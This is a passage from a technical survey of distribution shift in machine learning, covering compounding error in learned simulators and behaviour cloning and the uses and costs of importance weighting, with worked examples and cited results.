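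Zhao and Li also measured the shift directly. They used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a state into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on correct states reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so its reconstruction error, $F(u)$, indicates how far a state is from the training data. In the reaction simulation, $F$ and the simulation error rose together. In a fluid simulation with a learned pressure, the network's error was only about $10^{-5}$, yet the flow became rough and unphysical after 160 steps, and $F$ and the simulation error later rose sharply at the same time. These correlations don't establish whether the shift causes the simulation error or the reverse, since a simulation that has gone wrong for any reason will probably look unlike the training data.

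The stronger evidence comes from reducing the shift and checking whether accuracy improves. Zhao and Li add a penalty to the training loss (a *regulariser*):

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|y_i-\phi_\theta(u_i)\|^2+\lambda\,\big(\nabla F(u_i)^{\top}L(u_i,\phi_\theta(u_i))\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct output for the state $u_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla F(u_i)$ points in the direction that makes a state unfamiliar fastest, and $L(u_i,\phi_\theta(u_i))$ is the velocity the simulation would have at $u_i$. Their product is therefore the speed at which the simulation is leaving the sampled region. All the examples keep equal weights, but the penalty depends on the direction of the error. It is small when an error moves the simulation along the sampled states and large when an error moves it away from them.

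Zhao and Li work out the penalty's effect exactly for linear systems. If all the training states lie in a subspace, least squares learns how the system behaves inside the subspace and nothing about its behaviour outside. When the learned system is stable inside the subspace and unstable outside, the error of a plain fit grows at the faster, outside rate. With the penalty, the error first grows at the slower, inside rate, and the outside rate takes over later. Raising $\lambda$ delays this change. It also need not reduce accuracy on the training data, because correct trajectories never leave the subspace, so the true model has a penalty of zero.

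Zhao and Li tested the reaction simulation with five strengths of diffusion on two grids. They report relative error, the size of the error divided by the size of the correct state, so a forecast of zero everywhere would score 1. With the penalty, the error stayed below 0.3 in all ten settings. With least squares, it ranged from 0.68 to 410 and was below 1 in only one setting. The penalty helped most where diffusion was weak. Diffusion smooths out differences between neighbouring points, so it removes some of the errors by itself.

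### Training on rollouts and on noisy inputs

A *rollout* is a run in which the model receives its own outputs as inputs. Developers can put rollouts into the training loss. For a model $f_\theta$ that predicts the next state, $K$-step rollout training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\hat x_k-x_k\|^2,\qquad \hat x_0=x_0,\quad \hat x_k=f_\theta(\hat x_{k-1})$$

where $x_0, x_1, \dots$ is a recorded trajectory. With $K=1$ this is ordinary training. With a larger $K$, the loss includes the effect of each error on later steps, at inputs that the current model really produces. The method needs no new labels at those inputs, since it compares the rollout with the recorded states. Zhao and Li credit this kind of training with better results in two 2023 papers on turbulence by Shankar and colleagues, who included the accuracy of the whole trajectory in the loss.

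In the bent-line problem, a rollout loss on trajectories that start at $x=1$ selects the line $-x$, because that line reproduces the trajectories exactly. If the starting points were spread over the whole interval from −1 to 1, minimizing the loss would again give a compromise instead of $-x$, because true trajectories that start below zero move away from zero, while those generated by the line move towards it. Rollout training accounts for the inputs the model generates, but the developer still has to choose starting points that match the task.

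Long rollouts also take a lot of compute and are hard to train on. To compute how the parameters affect the last state, the training program must work backwards through every step of the simulation. The influence of an early output on a late state can grow by the same kind of multiplier as in Yin and Li's bound, so in an unstable system a few late steps can dominate the loss. Zhao and Li chose a penalty that covers only one step ahead partly to avoid this computation.

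Adding random noise to the training inputs takes less computation. In a next-state model, the target can stay the clean next state, which teaches the model to move back towards the correct trajectory after a small error. The noise widens the sampling measure. Zhao and Li compared noise training with their penalty in the fluid simulation by counting the steps until the relative error passed a fixed threshold. Flows with a higher Reynolds number are less damped by viscosity and more sensitive to small errors.

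| Grid | Reynolds number | Least squares | Noisy inputs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 32 | 100 | 435 | 477 | 506 |
| 128 × 32 | 500 | 120 | 321 | 452 |
| 256 × 64 | 100 | 602 | 651 | 636 |
| 256 × 64 | 500 | 148 | 398 | 402 |

On the finer grid, noise did about as well as the penalty, with differences within the reported spread. Noise did much worse in the reaction simulation, where its relative error was above 1 in all ten settings and higher than that of least squares in three. One likely reason is that random noise points in every direction equally, and a 64 × 64 grid has thousands of directions. The model's own errors probably push the simulation in only a few of them, which the noise seldom matches.

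### Does error have to grow with the horizon?

The quadratic bound gave behaviour cloning a reputation for being unsuited to long tasks. But in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the horizon need not matter if the model is trained with the *log loss* and the model family contains the expert. The log loss, which is also used to train language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expert's action.

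The simplest case is a finite family of $N$ policies and an expert with no randomness. Consider a policy that makes at least one mistake on a fraction $p$ of the expert's runs. The chance that it agrees with the expert throughout $n$ recorded runs is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in the family that fits all the recordings has

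$$p\;\le\;\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million policies, a thousand recorded runs and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 1.8%. The formula does not include the horizon, so the bound is the same for runs of 100 steps and runs of 10,000 steps.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. If 1.8% of 100-step runs contain one mistake each, the rate per step is 0.018%, and $H^2\varepsilon$ is 1.8 spoiled steps, or 1.8% of the run. For longer runs the rate per step is lower, because each recording supplies more examples. The result does change if the policy family grows with the horizon. If the policy has separate parameters for every step, $\log N$ is proportional to $H$. The guarantee is therefore most useful for models that apply the same parameters at each step, as language models do.

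The guarantee is weaker for an expert that acts partly at random, such as a writer who could continue a sentence in several ways. If runs are scored between 0 and 1, the general result is that the average score falls by at most $\sqrt{2\log(N/\delta)/n}$, which still does not include the horizon. The bound is 0.19 in the same example, and halving it takes four times as many recordings.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the family does not contain the expert. They consider language models, which write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and may have too little capacity to model all the text on the internet. The growth of errors in such models is also called exposure bias. They use the squared Hellinger distance to measure how much the model's probability distribution over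 whole sequences differs from the true source's. They construct cases in which the best model in the family is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the source, but log-loss training returns a model whose distance is at least of order $\varepsilon^2H$, up to a constant limit.

A long sequence can amplify the effect of misspecification even before the model's mistakes influence its later inputs. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 documents consist entirely of the letter *a*, and the remaining one is a random mixture of *a* and *b* in equal parts. The model can only choose one fixed probability of writing *b*, at least one in a million, and apply it at every position. Minimizing log loss sets this probability to the overall frequency of *b*, which is 0.05%. At that probability, 4.9% of the model's documents contain a *b* if they are 100 letters long, and 39% do if they are 1,000 letters long, compared with 0.1%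 of the real documents. A probability of one in a million would give a nearly perfect model, but its log loss on the rare mixed documents is so large that training does not select it. More data does not change this. The example has no feedback, because the model writes each letter independently of the ones before.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the training data contain enough information to avoid the growth. A known statistical method keeps the error within a constant multiple of the best model's, whatever the horizon $H$, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. For any method that minimises a sum of single-token losses, the multiple grows at least in proportion to $H$ in the worst case. They also show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can achieve a multiple that grows more slowly than every power of $H$, even for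 quite simple models. This does not rule out an efficient algorithm with a multiple like $\sqrt H$. When there are only two possible tokens, they give an efficient algorithm, for sequences of any length, whose multiple is about $H$ divided by any chosen constant.

Both of these papers measure whether the copy reproduces the expert's choices with the right probabilities, which makes sense for tokens or chess moves. But a robot's action is a list of real numbers, and a network will practically never predict it exactly. By the measures that Foster and colleagues use, two deterministic policies whose actions always differ by a billionth are as far apart as two policies can be. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies smooth, deterministic experts in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both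 with the expert in control and with no control at all. Even then, the error of a smooth, deterministic copy in use can exceed the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This result holds for every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning.

Errors can grow exponentially even in a system that damps them. Suppose a state $x$ shrinks to $0.9x$ at each step if nobody acts, and the expert always keeps it at exactly zero. The demonstrations then do not determine how the copy should react when $x$ is slightly off. If the copy adds $0.2x$, the state becomes $1.1x$ at each step, and a deviation of one millionth grows to about 190 in 200 steps. In this simple case, the copy could avoid the problem by doing nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues rule out this solution by constructing two systems,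 each with its own expert, that are indistinguishable from the demonstrations. Each expert stabilises its own system and destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither expert well. Any smooth deterministic copy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of them.

The argument depends on the learner not knowing the system's dynamics, and it leaves several possible remedies, including a less simple policy. In a simulation of their difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors, while a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better. *Action chunking*, in which the policy commits to four or eight actions before looking at the state again, improved the results further. This makes sense in a stable system, since errors have time to die away while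 the policy isn't reacting to them. Over long runs, however, every learned policy did worse than no control or purely random control, so these methods reduced the errors but didn't produce good control.

If the system itself is unstable, more complex policies do not help in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on some problems with unstable systems, errors grow exponentially for every policy and every algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone. The remaining remedy is better data. If the expert stabilises the system and its trajectories spread widely enough around the usual path, plain behaviour cloning has only limited compounding error, even in a system that would be unstable without control.

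## How does weighting training examples correct the mismatch, and what does it cost?

When the task distribution doesn't depend on the model, a developer can often correct the mismatch with the existing training data by multiplying each example's loss by its density ratio, $w(x)=\nu(x)/\rho(x)$. The expected weighted loss under the sampling measure equals the task risk, so the average over the training examples, $\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell_\theta(x_i)$, is an unbiased estimate of the task risk for any fixed parameters. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this weighting as the typical basis of classical methods for learning under a shifted distribution.

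In the earlier two-region example, 90 of the 100 training examples come from A and 10 from B, while the task draws half its inputs from each. Suppose the true output is 0 everywhere in A and 10 everywhere in B, and the model can only predict a single constant. The average label minimizes the average squared error, so unweighted training returns 1. Its squared error is 1 in A and 81 in B, which gives a task risk of 41. With weights of 5/9 in A and 5 in B, the examples from each region have a total weight of 50. Weighted training therefore returns 5, and the task risk falls to 25. The error in A rises from 1 to 25 because weighting changes how the error is divided between the regions without making the model more capable, so it helps mainly when the model is misspecified.

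### How many examples a weighted sample is worth

Half of the weighted answer in this example depends on ten labels. If the labels are noisy, those ten don't average out the noise as well as a hundred would. For labels with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $m$ labels has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

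$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the two-region example, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to about 278, so the effective sample size is 100²/278, or about 36. With equal weights, it would be 100.

The average of $w$ over the sampling measure is always 1, so for a large sample the effective sample size is about $n/\mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]$. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses the same expected square to bound variance. If a quantity never exceeds $c$ in absolute value, the variance of its weighted average over $n$ examples is at most $c^2\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]/n$.

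This cost can grow very quickly with the number of input dimensions. Suppose the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each, and the task's inputs follow the same distribution with its mean moved to 1 in every dimension. Dividing the densities gives

$$w(x)=e^{\,x_1+\dots+x_d-d/2},\qquad \mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]=e^{-d}\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{2x_1}\big)^d=e^{-d}\,e^{2d}=e^{d}$$

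because $\mathbb{E}\,e^{2x_1}=e^2$ for a standard Gaussian. For 100,000 training examples, $n/\mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]$ is then:

| Dimensions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36,800 |
| 2 | 13,500 |
| 5 | 674 |
| 10 | 4.5 |

In ten dimensions, half of the task's inputs have coordinates that add up to more than 10, but only about 78 of the 100,000 training inputs do. Even among those 78, a few have far more weight than the rest.

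The effective sample size computed from the actual weights can be much higher than this. In the ten-dimensional case, a typical sample would give about 100. Half of $\mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]$ comes from inputs whose coordinates add up to more than 20, but the largest sum among 100,000 training inputs is usually near 14. The sample lacks the inputs with the largest weights, so its weights look too even. A low computed value is therefore a reliable warning, but a high one is weaker evidence that the weights are safe.

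### A bound for weighted training

Training compares many settings of the parameters, so it needs the weighted average to be accurate for all of them at once. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved a guarantee of this kind for losses between 0 and 1, on the assumption that the weights are known exactly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the family satisfies

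$$R_\nu(\theta)\;\le\;\hat R_w(\theta)+2^{5/4}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]}\;\left(\frac{p\,\log\frac{2en}{p}+\log\frac4\delta}{n}\right)^{3/8}$$

Here $\hat R_w$ is the weighted training average, and $p$ is the *pseudo-dimension*, a measure of how flexible the family is. The bound requires the weights to have a finite expected square, but they don't need an upper limit.

For a family with $p=10$, 100,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the task risk under the one-dimensional Gaussian shift above is at most 0.31 more than the weighted training average. Under the ten-dimensional shift, the extra term is about 28, which makes the bound useless because the loss never exceeds 1. If $\mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]$ grows by some factor, the number of examples must grow by that factor to the power 4/3 to keep the bound the same, ignoring the logarithm.

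When the weights have an upper limit, the bound improves faster with more data, at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. But even very mild shifts can violate that condition. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05. Their densities are almost identical, yet the ratio between them grows without limit far from the centre. The expected square of the ratio is only 1.0025, because the huge weights belong to inputs that are very improbable under both distributions.

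Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on $\mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]$ is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose the weights are bounded above and the family contains a model that is wrong everywhere. Then, for large enough $n$, the weighted average differs from the risk of some model by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]-1)/4n}$, with probability above a small fixed constant.

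If the expected square of the weights is infinite, neither bound applies, and this can happen even with ordinary distributions. For two Gaussians, it is finite only if the standard deviation of the training inputs is more than about 0.71 times that of the task's inputs. Suppose both have mean 0, but the training inputs have standard deviation 1 and the task's inputs 10. The most extreme of $n$ training inputs then gets a weight of order $n^{0.99}$, so a handful of points almost entirely determine the fit. In a classification experiment by Cortes and colleagues, the training inputs had 0.3 times the spread of the task's, and weighted training was still wrong on nearly half of the task's inputs after 5,000 examples. At 0.75 times the spread, just above the threshold, it learned the task fairly quickly.

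### Outside the training data

Weighting can't correct for task inputs from regions that the training distribution never samples. Suppose 20% of the task's inputs lie in a third region, C, with no training inputs. The weighted average then estimates only the part of the task risk that comes from A and B, and the weights average 0.8 instead of 1. Rescaling the weights to average 1 removes this sign of the missing region, but the estimate still includes nothing from C.

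Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, study the simplified problem of estimating the average of an unknown bounded function over the task distribution. If the function is the loss of an already trained model, this average is the model's task risk. They point out that when the supports of the training and task distributions don't overlap, even knowing both densities exactly doesn't help.

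A region with very few training inputs is almost as bad. Adil and Błasiok show that if a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the task's inputs have a density ratio above $B$, any method needs on the order of $B/\varepsilon$ labelled examples to estimate the average to within $\varepsilon$. This is because the sampling measure gives those inputs a total probability of at most $2\varepsilon/B$. For example, if 2% of the task's inputs have a ratio above 1,000, a developer needs about 50,000 examples to expect to see one of them.

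### Estimating the weights from unlabelled inputs

In most applications nobody knows the density ratio, but developers often have unlabeled task inputs, such as molecules they plan to simulate or patients at the new hospital. They can estimate the ratio by comparing these inputs with the training inputs.

The most obvious way to compute the weights is to estimate the two densities separately and divide the task density by the training density. A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump of probability at each observed input and averages the bumps. It works with one or two input variables, but the number of observed inputs it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Division also magnifies errors in the denominator. If the true training density at some point is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0001, the weight there is ten times too large, although the estimate is off by less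 than 0.001.

For this reason, many researchers have thought separate estimation a bad idea in principle. Adil and Błasiok prove that it can work for classes of distributions that are easy to learn, such as Gaussians. They measure the error in an estimated distribution by the total difference between its density and the true one. Suppose the task distribution is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ and the sampling measure to within $\varepsilon/B$, and at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the task's inputs have a true ratio above $B/4$. Their algorithm averages the weighted values of the examples, counting as zero any example whose estimated ratio is above $B$. It then needs on the order of $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ labelled examples to achieve an error of order $\varepsilon$. The sampling measure has to be $B$ times more accurate because its errors affect the denominator of the ratio.

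For Gaussians they have a better result, which needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or $d/\varepsilon^2$ if both covariance matrices are the identity. This result assumes that the distance between the two means stays below a constant as $d$ grows. It therefore doesn't contradict the exponential growth in the table above, where a shift of 1 in every dimension puts the means $\sqrt d$ apart.

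*Kernel mean matching* avoids densities altogether. It computes a list of features $\Phi(x)$ for each input, such as the input's coordinates and their squares, and looks for weights that make the average features of the training inputs match those of the task inputs $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$:

$$\min_{0\le w_i\le B}\;\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\Phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Phi(x'_j)\Big\|^2$$

A kernel lets the method use a very long, even infinite, list of features without writing it out. If the match is exact, the weighted average is right for every function that is a linear combination of the features. It can be wrong for other functions, so the method fails when the features don't describe how the loss varies across inputs. The method also gives weights only for the training inputs in the sample, with no formula for weighting new ones.

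The standard guarantee for kernel mean matching assumes that the ratio is at most $B$ and that the target function has size at most $M$, as measured by the kernel. About $(MB/\varepsilon)^2$ labelled examples and $(M/\varepsilon)^2$ task inputs are then enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. Adil and Błasiok observe that the same guarantee holds for a naive method that fits a function to the training examples without weights and averages its predictions over the task inputs. So if kernel mean matching does better in practice, as people widely report, this theory doesn't explain why.

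A third approach fits the ratio itself. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, which Sugiyama and colleagues introduced in 2008, models the weight as a sum of bumps with non-negative heights. It chooses the heights by solving

$$\max_{\hat w}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\log\hat w(x'_j)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat w(x_i)=1$$

The constraint makes $\hat w\rho$ behave like a probability density, and maximising the average logarithm brings that density as close as possible to $\nu$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The method doesn't divide by an estimated density, but the user has to choose the width of the bumps, usually by cross-validation. Bumps that are too narrow give nearly all the weight to a few training inputs that happen to lie near a task input, while bumps that are too wide make the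 weights almost equal, so they correct very little. When the inputs have many dimensions, hardly any training input is close to a task input, so there may be no width that works well.

The last of the common methods uses a classifier. Mix equal numbers of training and task inputs, and train a classifier to predict which set each input came from. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier gives an input $x$ a probability of $\rho(x)/(\rho(x)+\nu(x))$ of belonging to the training set, so

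$$w(x)=\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{training}\mid x)}-1$$

Any good classifier, including a neural network, can estimate the probability that an input came from the training set. But when that probability is small, the weight is very sensitive to it. A probability of 0.01 gives a weight of 99, and 0.001 gives 999, so the probabilities have to be accurate, and a classifier that picks the right set most of the time can still give bad weights. A flexible classifier can also memorise which set each input came from. It then gives every training input a probability near 1, and all the weights fall towards zero.

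Until recently nobody had proved how much data the classifier method needs from start to finish. Adil and Błasiok prove this for *logistic regression*, in which the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of chosen features. They assume that both distributions belong to the same *exponential family*, a broad type of distribution that includes the Gaussian. The logarithm of the density ratio is then linear in a fixed list of features, so logistic regression on those features can represent the ratio exactly. A second theorem covers a kernel version of logistic regression and requires only that the logarithm of the ratio be smooth enough for the kernel, even if the two densities are highly irregular.

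In both cases the number of examples is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the error would take 256 times as much data. The number actually needed is probably lower. For Gaussians with identity covariance, a more specialised argument reduces it to about $d/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. All these results concern the average of one fixed function. Training a model on the weighted examples is a harder problem and would need further arguments.

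### Flattening the weights

Even exact weights can leave too few effective examples. A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda=0$ makes every weight 1, which is ordinary training, while $\lambda=1$ keeps the full density ratio. Values in between shrink the large weights and raise the small ones.

In the two-region example, suppose each label has random noise with a standard deviation of 30. Part of the error on the task is then the misfit of the constant that training would return without noise, and the rest is the variance that the noise adds.

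| Power | Constant without noise | Effective sample size | Error from misfit | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 80 | 31.25 | 11.25 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 36 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Full weighting does no better than no weighting here, and the square root of the weights does better than both. Full weighting would do best with less noise, and no weighting would do best with much more noise. More data has the same effect as less noise, which is consistent with Shimodaira's result that the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model in large samples.

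For the Gaussian shift, multiplying the training density by the flattened weight $w^\lambda$ and rescaling gives a Gaussian with mean $\lambda$ in each dimension, so a power of 0.5 trains the model for a distribution halfway between the training data and the task. The effective sample size becomes $n\,e^{-d\lambda^2}$. In ten dimensions, 100,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 8,200 at a power of 0.5, compared with 4.5 at a power of 1.

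The developer still has to choose the power without any task labels. Ordinary cross-validation is the wrong tool. It fits the model on part of the data and measures the error on the rest, so it estimates the risk under the sampling measure. In the two-region example without noise, it would score the three constants at 9, 11.25 and 25, and pick no weighting. Sugiyama and colleagues proposed *importance-weighted cross-validation* in 2007 to correct this. For each candidate power, it computes

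$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f_\lambda^{(-i)}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of $x_i$, and $f_\lambda^{(-i)}$ is the model fitted with power $\lambda$ on the parts of the data that don't include example $i$. The developer then picks the power with the lowest score. The fit uses the flattened weights, but the score always uses the full density ratio, so that it estimates the task risk.

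The score therefore has the same high variance that flattening is meant to avoid. For two fixed constants, 2.5 and 5, the true difference in task risk is 6.25, but noise in the 100 labels gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 25. On a sample this small and noisy, the procedure would often pick the wrong power.

### Averaging over several powers

If the data can't reliably identify the best power, it may be safer to average over several. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit a model for each power on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, up to 1, and combine the fits in shares that add up to 1. They choose the shares by estimating the task risk of each combination. The estimate starts with how far the combination's predictions on the unlabelled task inputs are from those of the fully weighted fit, which stands in for the best possible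 fit because its bias vanishes as the data grow. The fully weighted fit is at distance zero from itself, so this measure alone would always select it. They therefore add a penalty for the noise that a combination shares with the stand-in.

The theory covers squared error and models that are linear in a fixed list of features, and it assumes that the density ratio has an upper limit. If the model is misspecified, and the error in the estimated ratios is small compared with the model's unavoidable error, the method does as well in the long run as the best combination of the fits. If the model is well specified, and the penalty grows with the sample size, the shares concentrate on powers near zero under some further conditions. A developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the model is misspecified, although the theory requires the penalty to grow in the well-specified case and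 limits how fast it can grow in the misspecified case.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on US birth records. They trained linear models on small samples of the 2016 records to predict birth weight, then evaluated them on the 2024 records. The weights for the training examples came from KLIEP. The table shows how far each method's squared error was above that of the best method in each repetition, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

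| Labelled examples | No weights | Full weights | Power from weighted cross-validation | Average over powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 150 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Averaging had the smallest gap at every sample size, for a version of the method whose penalty grows with the logarithm of the sample size. But full weighting did worse than no weighting throughout, so the test mainly shows the danger of weighting too strongly. The differences are also tiny in practice, with only 0.004 squared kilograms between the best and worst columns even with 50 examples.

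### Capping the largest weights

Instead of flattening all the weights, many practitioners cap them, replacing every weight above some limit with the limit. In the birth records, capping the largest tenth of the weights gave almost the same errors as full weighting. In the classification experiment by Cortes and colleagues, capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect capping to be less useful when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. They got better results by sorting the weights into groups by size and giving every example the average weight of its group, choosing the number of groups by cross-validation.

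A stronger case for capping comes from Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*. They combine training data from several sources that share the same true function but have different input distributions and different amounts of noise. Their method caps the density ratio of each source and divides by that source's noise variance. The accuracy then depends on an effective sample size of a different kind, which adds up over the sources:

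$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sum_{j}\frac{n_j}{(1+s_j)\,\sigma_j^2}$$

For source $j$, $n_j$ is the number of examples, $\sigma_j^2$ is the noise variance, and $s_j$ measures how widely the density ratio varies. With a noise variance of 1, for example, 10,000 examples from the task distribution ($s=0$) and 90,000 from a source with $s=9$ are together equivalent to 19,000 examples from the task distribution. Xu and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. They also give a version that estimates the noise and the size of the shift from the data, and show that it reaches the same rate under further assumptions.

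The theorem assumes that very large density ratios are as rare as large values of a Gaussian variable. The ratio between two Gaussians with shifted means doesn't satisfy this, because its logarithm is Gaussian, which gives the ratio itself much heavier tails. So the theorem doesn't cover the example in which the cost of weighting grew exponentially.

### Weighting in fewer dimensions

Some of the variation in the weights may be unnecessary. Suppose all ten coordinates shift in the Gaussian example, but the correct output depends only on the first. Weighting for all ten shifts leaves 4.5 effective examples out of 100,000. A model that uses only the first coordinate needs to correct only for that coordinate's shift, which leaves 36,800. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* recommends reducing the dimension for this reason, by selecting features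 or combining them linearly.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang et al., 2026) extends the idea to features that a neural network learns. A network first learns to compress each input into a short list of numbers, called a *representation*, that should keep the information that predicts the label. A classifier then estimates the density ratio between the training and task representations. Finally, a second network learns to predict the label from the representation, using those ratios as weights. The weight of a representation is the average of the original weights over all training inputs that share it, and this averaging never increases the expected square of the weights.

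The theory covers problems with two possible labels. It assumes that the density ratio stays between fixed limits and that the representation is *sufficient*, meaning that once it is known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. If inputs have $p$ coordinates and the representation has $d$, the bound on the excess risk shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ instead of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$, where $\beta$ measures how smooth the functions are. For $\beta=2$ and a representation of 5 numbers, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data. With 100 raw coordinates, it takes $2^{52}$ times as much, so more data barely improves that bound in practice.

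Jiao and colleagues compared four variants on six synthetic and real datasets, and the full method had the highest average accuracy. The main risk comes from the first stage, where the network learns its representation from the training labels alone. If a feature matters on the task but hardly varies in the training data, training may not preserve it. Losing that feature can turn a covariate shift into a concept shift, as information missing from medical records can, and weighting doesn't correct a concept shift. Jiao and colleagues include this error as a separate term in their general bound, but the faster rates assume it is zero.

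## Do weights change what a large neural network learns?

Weights change which inputs a model fits most closely when it cannot fit them all, but a large neural network may fit all $n$ training examples exactly. Every loss $\ell_i$ is then zero, so the weighted average $\frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i$ is zero for any positive weights, and weighted and unweighted training have the same set of best solutions. For an over-parameterised network, this set contains many functions that agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere. Weights can therefore matter only by changing which of these functions training reaches.

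### How long training cancels the weights

Classifiers are usually trained with the log loss, also called cross-entropy. A linear classifier predicts a class, $+1$ or $-1$, from the sign of a score $\theta\cdot x$. The *margin* of an example with true class $y$ is $m=y\,\theta\cdot x$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. For large margins the log loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so it never reaches zero. If the data are *separable*, meaning that some parameters classify every example correctly, then doubling those parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss without moving the boundary between the classes. The parameters therefore keep growing as long as training continues.

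This growth cancels the effect of the weights. Weighting an example by $w$ is the same as subtracting $\log w$ from its margin $m$, because $w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$. A weight of 256 subtracts about 5.5, which is a lot from a margin of around 5 but very little from one of around 500.

For example, take one negative example at $x=-1$ and one positive example at $x=+1$, and give the positive one a weight of 256. The classifier has a slope and an intercept, both starting at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them in tiny steps to reduce the weighted sum of $e^{-m}$. After training time $t$, the margins are $\log(1+2t)$ for the negative example and $\log(1+512t)$ for the positive one. The boundary is then at:

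| Training time | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 |
| 100 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | −0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.16 |

With equal weights, it would be at 0 throughout. The weight has a large effect early in training, and this effect fades very slowly because the margins grow only with the logarithm of training time.

The boundary at 0 is the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples. Soudry and colleagues had proved that gradient descent on separable data brings a linear classifier to this boundary when the examples have equal weights. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why whole-number weights don't change the result. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and extra copies don't change which boundary is farthest from the nearest examples.

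*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves the same result for any positive weights within fixed limits. For a class of nonlinear networks, it shows that the smallest margin, relative to the size of the parameters, approaches the same maximum whatever the weights. The nonlinear result is weaker because two different networks can have the same smallest margin.

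### Tests on images and text

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether ordinary networks behave this way. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The class weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data, that number had no clear relationship to the weights.

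The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 82% is based on majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the random variation. But they suggest that the weights made little difference beyond what chance produces.

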